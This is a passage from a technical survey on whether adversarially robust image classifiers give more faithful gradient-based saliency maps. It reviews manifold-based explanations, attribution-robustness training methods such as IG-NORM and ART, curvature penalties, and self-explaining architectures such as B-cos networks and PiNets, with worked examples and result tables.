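In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. To test this, they trained a generative model on each of MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used it to map any image to a nearby natural-looking one. On all three datasets, adversarial examples lay closer to their natural-looking versions for robust networks than for ordinary ones, and stronger attacks during training reduced the distance further. They examined the boundary itself only in a two-dimensional toy problem, where the tilt did disappear.

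#### Measuring the share in the tangent space

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues measured how much of a map lies in the tangent space by dividing the length of the map's projection onto that space by the length of the map. For the gradient (1, 10) in the example above, the result is 0.10. To know the tangent space exactly, they trained a generative model on handwritten digits and used it to generate a new dataset from 10 underlying variables. Each image had 1,024 pixels, so even a random map would score about $\sqrt{10/1024}\approx0.1$.

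The average fraction was 0.31 for an ordinary network's gradient, 0.40 for gradient times input and 0.68 for the gradient of a network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. Even at 0.68, only 46 percent of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space. The average changed in the same direction on three other datasets, two of them medical.

In a user study, people found the part of a digit map inside the tangent space easier to recognise than the part outside it in all 580 comparisons. This is less informative than it seems, because the tangent space consists of ways to deform a digit, and even random noise would look somewhat like a digit after projection onto it. On CIFAR-10, participants judged that gradient times input, which lies closer to the manifold on average, highlighted the object better than the plain gradient did in 217 of 253 comparisons. Both results concern how plausible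 the maps look to people. Bordt and colleagues say they don't claim that existing models' gradients are good explanations.

#### Off-manifold robustness

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* connects the tangent space to robustness with a theorem. Add Gaussian noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of the noise perpendicular to the tangent space. A model is robust off the manifold if $u_{\text{off}}$ causes only a small share of the total change in output. As the noise shrinks, that share equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold:

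$$\lim_{\sigma\to0}\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}=\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

For $x_1+10x_2$ both sides are $100/101$, or about 0.99. The proof is short because, for tiny noise, the change in output is $\nabla f\cdot u$. This holds for every differentiable model, robust or not, so the theorem can't explain why robust training, which in its standard form treats all directions alike, should make a model robust off the manifold in particular.

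The paper supports that step with an informal argument, which it acknowledges is not rigorous. A penalty on the gradient's squared length splits into a part on the manifold and a part off it. Reducing the off-manifold part doesn't affect how well the model separates the training images, but reducing the on-manifold part does, so training should reduce the off-manifold part first.

Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. The researchers estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and added noise either inside that space (on the manifold) or outside it (off the manifold). Networks with little or no robust training reacted more strongly to noise off the manifold than on it. More robust training steadily reduced the reaction to noise off the manifold, while the reaction to noise on it stayed roughly constant. With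 still more robust training, the reaction to noise on the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The pattern was the same for three training methods, and it fits the earlier finding that gradients look best at intermediate robustness.

The paper also divides each image into a *signal*, which carries information about the class, and a *distractor*, which doesn't. A second theorem shows that the best classifier one could build, knowing exactly how the images of each class arise, has zero gradient on the distractor. To test trained networks, the researchers added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

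In this theorem, the data determine what counts as signal. If most wolves in the training set stand on snow, the snow is part of the signal, and the ideal classifier's gradient can highlight the snow instead of the wolf. The paper hypothesizes that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. This hypothesis fails when the data contain such a shortcut. It also gives little guidance when nearly everything in the image is informative, as the paper notes for datasets with many varied classes.

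#### How far robust networks are from the manifold

Even the most robust current networks confidently classify a much wider range of images than natural ones. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90 percent confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. This was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks, compared with about 10 for real images of a class by the same measure. The generated images were recognisable only for a few classes in the most robust networks.

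These samples start far from any photograph, so they don't contradict measurements of gradients at real images. The confidence cut-off also complicates the comparison, since robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of only 60 to 70 percent. But the result limits what "on the manifold" can mean, because a robust network may have a fairly natural-looking gradient at a photograph and still be confident about many images that no person would recognise.

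Gradients that align with the data may also help an attacker reconstruct it. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that attackers could generally reconstruct the people in a face classifier's training data more recognisably when the classifier was more robust. They suggested aligned gradients as a possible reason but didn't measure the alignment.

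### Whether alignment causes robustness

Aligned gradients also occur without adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) studied randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the image. They changed ImageNet photographs step by step towards another class. With an ordinary ResNet-50 the photographs only became noisier, but with a smoothed one they took on features of the new class. More smoothing tended to produce a single coherent object, while less smoothing tended to produce scattered parts of one. They judged the images by eye and did not settle the cause.

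The procedure follows the average of logit gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image, which is what SmoothGrad computes. Here the classifier being explained is itself smoothed, so most of the gap between the map and the classifier disappears. A small gap remains because the classifier averages probabilities, while the map averages gradients of logits.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) reversed the experiment in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks directly to have aligned gradients and found that the networks became substantially more robust, with better alignment giving more robustness. Alignment also improved existing forms of adversarial training. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had reported a similar result. It used each image's saliency map during training to imitate adversarial perturbations, and robustness improved more with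 finer maps.

In 2019, Etmann and colleagues pointed out a possible confounder in such experiments. A penalty that rewards alignment can also shrink the gradient, and smaller gradients make a network more robust whatever they look like. Crediting alignment itself would require comparing networks whose gradients are equally large but differently aligned. Logit gradients that look aligned also cannot guarantee robustness by themselves, because adding the same function of the input to every logit could make the maps look aligned without changing any prediction. The link that Ganz and colleagues found therefore depends on how networks train and does not follow logically from aligned gradients.

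### From a cleaner map to a faithful one

Sparsity is a property of the map alone, alignment relates the map to the photograph, and the manifold account relates it to the data. None of these theories covers whether the map matches what the classifier relied on. A map can therefore do well on all three and still leave out what the user needs to know, as a small example shows.

Let $h$ and $s$ measure how clearly a photograph shows a gazelle's horns and its stripe. Both vary among real gazelles, so changing either one keeps the photograph on the manifold. One classifier outputs $h$ and the other outputs $\max(h,s)$, and each labels the photograph "gazelle" when its output is above 0.5. The two classifiers compare as follows on a photograph with $h=1$ and $s=0.95$.

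| | $h$ | $\max(h,s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Output after hiding the horns | 0 | 0.95 |

The two maps are identical, as sparse as possible and entirely on the manifold. Yet the first classifier fails when the horns are removed, while the second is barely affected. The second is also more robust, because an attacker has to weaken both cues. Training for robustness can therefore lead a classifier to use several redundant cues, and the gradient may then show only one of them.

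The gradient would be a better guide to such changes if robust training made networks more nearly linear around each photograph. Etmann and colleagues suggest that it does on ImageNet, where the alignment term's share of their bound rose from less than 0.55 to almost 0.85 as robustness increased. On MNIST, the share fell sharply. But this share only shows how little the biases contribute, and the gradient of a network without biases can still change abruptly, as the gradient of $\max(h,s)$ does where $h=s$.

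Kim and colleagues noted that a gradient can look recognisable without describing the network, and tested the two properties separately. On CIFAR-10 they used ROAR, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and retrains the network, and a variant that removes the lowest-scoring pixels instead. Stronger attacks during adversarial training improved the gradients' results in nearly every setting, but accuracy on ordinary images fell almost in step. They concluded that adversarial training makes gradients reflect the network's internal representation better. But ROAR measures information about the label, not what the original network relied on, so a robust network's gradient could do better on it even if, like the map of $\max(h,s)$, the gradient omitted a cue that the network would fall back on.

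## Training or building a classifier so that its gradients explain it

Adversarial training is meant to protect the prediction, and it changes the gradient only as a side effect. Some researchers have added penalties to the training loss for gradients that are large, unstable or unlike the image. Others have designed networks that compute their output as a sum of pixel scores, so the scores that explain the output are also the ones that produce it.

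### Penalising the size of the gradient

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez add the squared length of the loss gradient to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\|_2^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With two classes, the loss gradient has length $(1-P)\,\|\nabla S_1-\nabla S_2\|$, where $P$ is the probability of the correct class, so a network could lower the penalty by becoming more confident. At a logit difference of 5, $1-P$ is 0.0067. Doubling both logits doubles their gradients but reduces $1-P$ to 0.000045, which makes the penalised gradient about 74 times smaller and doesn't change the displayed map. The trained networks don't seem to have lowered the penalty this way, because they gave the wrong classes more probability than ordinary networks did.

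On three datasets of digits and letters, the penalised networks resisted attacks that were computed on other networks. They generally did better than adversarially trained networks once the perturbations were larger than those used in training. They seemed vulnerable to attacks computed on themselves. On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against such attacks. The penalty reduced accuracy only a little, but Ross and Doshi-Velez considered only values of $\lambda$ that kept at least 97 percent of the ordinary accuracy. It slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

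They also showed 11 people digits that an attack had altered until the network classified them as different digits. Participants found the mistake reasonable for 81.5 percent of the house numbers when the network was trained with the penalty and 63.3 percent when it was not. On MNIST, the figures were 41.8 and 26.0 percent. The attack follows the gradient, so this suggests that the penalised gradients pointed towards recognisable features of the other digit. But the evidence is thin, because the differences were not statistically significant and a mistake also counted as reasonable if the participant could no longer recognise any digit.

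A version of adversarial training has nearly the same effect as the gradient penalty. Suppose the attacker has no fixed budget but pays for the size of the perturbation $\delta$. Near the image the loss rises by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the loss gradient, so the attacker's best net gain is

$$\max_\delta\Big(g\cdot\delta-\frac{1}{2\rho}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big)=\frac{\rho}{2}\|g\|_2^2$$

This is the penalty above with $\lambda=\rho/2$. Penalising the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ instead gives $\frac{\rho}{2}\|g\|_1^2$, which favours sparse gradients. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) trains networks with norm-regularised attacks to give their gradient maps a chosen structure. It reports that, on Imagenette, this preserved the maps' fidelity better than processing them after training. That is plausible because deleting small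 scores from a finished map hides sensitivities the network still has, while training can remove those sensitivities.

### Penalising changes in the attribution

A small gradient can still change direction from one image to the next. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, therefore penalise the attribution of a change in the loss. They apply Integrated Gradients to the loss, with the original image $x$ as the baseline and a perturbed image $x'$ as the input. Their first objective, IG-NORM, is

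$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1$$

where $x'$ ranges over the images within the perturbation budget. By completeness, the scores add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. If the penalty used this plain sum, with $\lambda=1$, the objective would be exactly that of adversarial training. But scores of 5 and −5 add up to 0, so the plain sum can miss a large change in attribution, whereas the sum of absolute values is 10. A second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, combines the two:

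$$\max_{x'}\Big\{\ell(x',y)+\beta\,\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big\}$$

Chen and colleagues tested both on four datasets, using the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues on Integrated Gradients maps. The last column of the table shows the share of the highest-scoring pixels that remained so after the attack.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Overlap of top pixels |
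|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial | 85.7% | 73.0% | 46.1% |
| Fashion MNIST, IG-NORM | 85.1% | 66.0% | 59.2% |
| Fashion MNIST, IG-SUM-NORM | 85.4% | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Flowers, ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Flowers, adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Flowers, IG-NORM | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% |
| Flowers, IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% |

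Both objectives kept more of the top pixels in place than adversarial training did, and reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The claim that they consistently made attributions more robust is slightly too strong, because IG-NORM produced a little lower rank correlation between maps than adversarial training did on these two datasets.

The penalty also doesn't directly control the map a user sees, which normally uses a black image as its baseline rather than a neighbouring photograph. For example, a classifier with output $\min(1,\,2\max(x_1,x_2))$ returns 1 at the two-pixel images (0.91, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.91) and everywhere between them, so the attribution of the change is zero and there is nothing to penalise. But with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first pixel for the first image and to the second pixel for the second.

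The penalty was also hard to reduce during training. On MNIST, the ordinary part of the IG-NORM loss ended at about 1, while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues found that training became very unstable in deeper networks, and suspected that the second derivatives the method requires were the cause.

### Making the gradient resemble the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, avoid comparing maps with each other. If the gradient stays close to the image wherever the image moves within the budget, two nearby images must have similar gradients. Their method, ART, measures the mismatch between a gradient $g$ and the image by $d(g,x)=1-\cos(g,x)$ and adds the following term to the loss:

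$$L_{\text{attr}}=\log\Big(1+\exp\big(d(g^{y},x)-d(g^{k},x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $g^y$ is the gradient of the correct class's logit, and $g^k$ is the gradient of the highest logit among the wrong classes. The term is small when $g^y$ resembles the image and $g^k$ doesn't. Training searches for the perturbed image that maximizes this term, then lowers both the term and the ordinary loss on that image.

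| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Overlap of top pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.3% | 0.0% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 44.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ART | 89.8% | 37.6% | 92.9% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 92.8% | 50.1% | 39.7% |
| SVHN, ART | 95.5% | 43.6% | 61.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ART gave much more stable Integrated Gradients maps than adversarial training and lost less accuracy. On SVHN it barely improved on ordinary training by this measure, though the rank correlation between maps rose from 0.57 to 0.73. Singh and colleagues also report better results than Chen and colleagues on traffic signs and flowers, but the comparison isn't direct because they reuse Chen and colleagues' published figures. On flowers, Singh and colleagues' ordinarily trained network already had far more stable maps than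 Chen and colleagues' did (38.2 percent overlap against 8.1).

Resemblance to the image is an odd target for an explanation, because adding the same function of the image to every logit can create that resemblance without changing any prediction. Training must have changed the ART networks in more than this way, because this addition alone would have left their accuracy under attack at zero.

Singh and colleagues argue that ART produces better maps because boxes drawn from them locate objects more accurately. On photographs of birds, boxes drawn from the gradients of a ResNet-50 located the bird in 50.2 percent of cases after ordinary training, 66.7 percent after adversarial training and 82.7 percent after ART. The networks' accuracy was 81.1, 70.3 and 77.5 percent, respectively. They consider it an advantage that the map covers the whole bird instead of its most distinctive part. This helps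 with finding birds, but if the network recognises the species by its beak, the user learns less about the prediction from a map of the whole bird. With CAM maps, which depend on the last convolutional layer, ART did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Penalising curvature

The bound on how far an attack can turn the gradient depends on the score's second derivatives, so another option is to make those small during training. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use the loss

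$$\ell(x,y)+\zeta\,\|H(x)\|_F^2$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the winning class's output with respect to the pixels, and $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. Computing $H$ takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a single CIFAR-10 image. They avoid this by drawing a random vector $v$ and differentiating the single number $v\cdot\nabla S$, which gives $Hv$. The squared length of $Hv$ equals $\|H\|_F^2$ on average. In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist, so the penalty has nothing to act on. The method therefore needs a smoothed ReLU in the classifier itself, not just in the copy used for explanation. They also add weight decay, because smaller weights lower the bound on $H$.

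They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 by adding Gaussian noise of 2.5 percent of the pixel range and correlating the maps before and after. The average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for the plain gradient, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for a form of LRP based on the $z^+$ rule. Random noise is a weaker test than the attacks that Chen, Singh and their colleagues used.

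The effect on accuracy depends on the strength of each measure. Moderate weight decay raised accuracy. The best networks reached 88 percent, and none without weight decay reached 86.5 percent. Strong weight decay, a very smooth activation function or a large $\zeta$ all lowered accuracy. Moderate settings may therefore make maps more stable with less loss of accuracy than many other methods, at least on small images.

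*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) ignores curvature and trains the network to widen the gaps between pixel scores, so that an attack has to move the scores further before two pixels swap ranks. The drawback is that when two neighbouring pixels carry the same information, the most natural classifier would weight them equally, but a gap between their scores requires it to weight one more heavily.

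### Whether stable maps make predictions robust

Several of these networks were trained for stable maps and also resisted attacks on the prediction. That raises the converse of the hope behind robust training, namely that stabilising explanations is itself a way to make predictions robust. For the plain gradient this can't hold in general, since a linear classifier has a perfectly stable gradient map and can still be easy to attack. For complete maps there is a proof, which Singh and colleagues give in a few lines. If the scores in a map $A$ always add up to the class score, up to a constant, then

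$$|S_c(x)-S_c(x')|\le\|A(x)-A(x')\|_1$$

because a sum can't change by more than its terms do. The same holds for a map of the difference between two logits. As long as that map moves by less than the difference itself, the prediction can't switch from one class to the other. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) similarly presents attributional robustness as an extension of the objective for robust predictions.

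The inequality concerns the actual scores, whereas tests of stability usually compare rankings or rescaled pictures. Suppose a linear classifier outputs $100x_1+50x_2$ from pixel values centred on zero, and the sign of the output decides the class. At (0.01, 0.01), gradient times input gives scores of (1, 0.5) and the output is 1.5. At (−0.01, −0.01), the scores are (−1, −0.5) and the output is −1.5. The class has flipped, but a heatmap of the scores' absolute values is the same in both cases. A steady heatmap therefore doesn't show that the prediction is secure.

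The experiments with IG-NORM and ART don't show how much of the robustness came from the stable map. IG-NORM raised accuracy under attack on Fashion MNIST from almost zero to 66 percent without training directly on the attacked images' loss. But its penalty is always at least as large as $|\ell(x')-\ell(x)|$, so it limits how much an attack can raise the loss, as adversarial training does. ART trains the classifier on perturbed images, which could itself make the classifier more robust.

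Comparing the trained networks gives little support for a close link between stable maps and robust predictions. On CIFAR-10, ART produced more stable maps than adversarial training but less robust predictions. On SVHN, adversarial training made predictions far more robust than the ordinary network's, but the top pixels were less stable. Which method gives more robust predictions also depends on the attack. Against an $\ell_2$ attack on CIFAR-10, which neither method had trained for, ART kept 39.7 percent accuracy and adversarial training kept 29.7 percent.

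*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* builds training perturbations from saliency maps, but reports that using hand-drawn boxes or outlines of the object also makes the network more robust. Hand-drawn boxes contain no information about the classifier, so robustness can improve because the perturbations fall on the object, even without an explanation of the network.

### Limiting the slope by design

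A network's architecture can also guarantee that small perturbations won't change its predictions. A function is 1-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than that distance. If the sign of a 1-Lipschitz output $f(x)$ decides between two classes, no perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|$ can change the decision. Parseval networks, which *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* lists among the defences, push every layer towards being 1-Lipschitz.

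In the best case, the gradient has length 1 all the way from the image to the boundary. The image $x-f(x)\,\nabla f(x)$ then lies on the boundary, and no image on the boundary is closer to $x$, so the map shows the smallest change that would undo the decision. It doesn't show what would happen if somebody covered the gazelle's horns.

Nor does the design stabilise the map, since $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is 1-Lipschitz and its gradient still jumps where the two pixels are equal.

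### Networks that add up pixel scores

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object to gradients on principle, because a gradient is a by-product of the computation and the network doesn't use it to form the prediction. They propose pseudo-linear networks, or PiNets, which compute

$$\hat y=a+\sum_i\pi_i(x)\,z_i$$

The features $z_i$ are ones a person can interpret, such as the pixels. An encoder extracts information from the image, a decoder turns it into one coefficient $\pi_i(x)$ per feature, and the last step multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds the results. For any one image, the network works like a linear model, and the coefficients are the explanation.

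B-cos networks reach a similar form by changing each neuron. A neuron with a weight vector $w$ of length 1 outputs

$$|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;w\cdot x$$

so it responds strongly only when its input points in the same direction as its weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, and multiplying these matrices together gives coefficients that reproduce the network's output exactly. Lobet and Chiaromonte don't count this as an aligned explanation, because the coefficients appear only after somebody collapses all the layers into one.

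#### How an exact map can mislead

A B-cos neuron's coefficients can reproduce its output exactly without showing how each pixel affects it. With $B=2$, $w=(1,0)$ and $x=(0.6,0.8)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is $0.6\cdot0.6=0.36$. The coefficients are $(0.6,0)$, so the pixels' contributions are 0.36 and 0, which add up exactly to the output. But setting the second pixel to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 0.6. The second pixel had been lowering the output by reducing the first pixel's coefficient, which the map doesn't show.

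A pseudo-linear network can hide a cue in the same way. Let $s$ measure how much snow a photograph contains and $f$ how clearly it shows a wolf's face, and let the output be $s\cdot f$. One network computes $s$ as the coefficient and applies it to the face, so its map attributes the output entirely to the face. Another computes $f$ as the coefficient and applies it to the snow, so its map attributes the output entirely to the snow. The two networks give the same output for every photograph, and both maps are exact and belong to the step that forms the prediction. Yet a reader could not tell from the first map that the network fails without snow. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that the coefficients may highlight something other than what they depend on.

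In one experiment, they trained 30 networks of each type to decide whether an image from ToyShapes, a synthetic dataset, contained a triangle among squares and circles. PiNets with a very simple decoder classified the images accurately, but their maps located the triangles hardly better than chance. The encoder could compute the answer by itself and pass it through the decoder, which then spread it over arbitrary pixels.

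With a decoder made of convolutional layers, the maps did fall on the triangles. They scored much better than Grad-CAM's maps when both methods used continuous scores. Some of this lead may come from scaling. Values close to 0 and 1 do better on the measure, and the decoder's last step pushes scores towards them, while Lobet and Chiaromonte divided the Grad-CAM scores by the largest value in the test set. When they converted the maps to binary masks, using the best cut-off for each method, the standard PiNet lost its lead, and only versions with extra training or averaging over ten networks matched Grad-CAM. Training on 25 correct maps along with the class labels made the PiNets' maps nearly perfect.

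#### Accuracy

ToyShapes can't show whether the design lowers accuracy, because nearly every network can solve the task, and Lobet and Chiaromonte kept only networks with at least 98 percent accuracy on held-out images. The PiNets took about twice as long to train as the ordinary networks.

Their second test used satellite images of floods. They trained a PiNet only on the number of flooded pixels in each image, and a comparison network with the same encoder and decoder on maps that marked every flooded pixel. The PiNet's error in the flooded area was less than half as large (1,110 against 2,582 pixels), as one would expect from a network trained on that number. Its maps of the water were worse: their overlap with the hand-drawn maps was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for the other network. The PiNet's maps are still impressive given how little information it was trained on, but water is easier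 to map this way than the evidence for a gazelle. The flooded area is by definition a sum over pixels, so adding up pixel scores fits the task, whereas the evidence for a gazelle may lie in how its parts combine.
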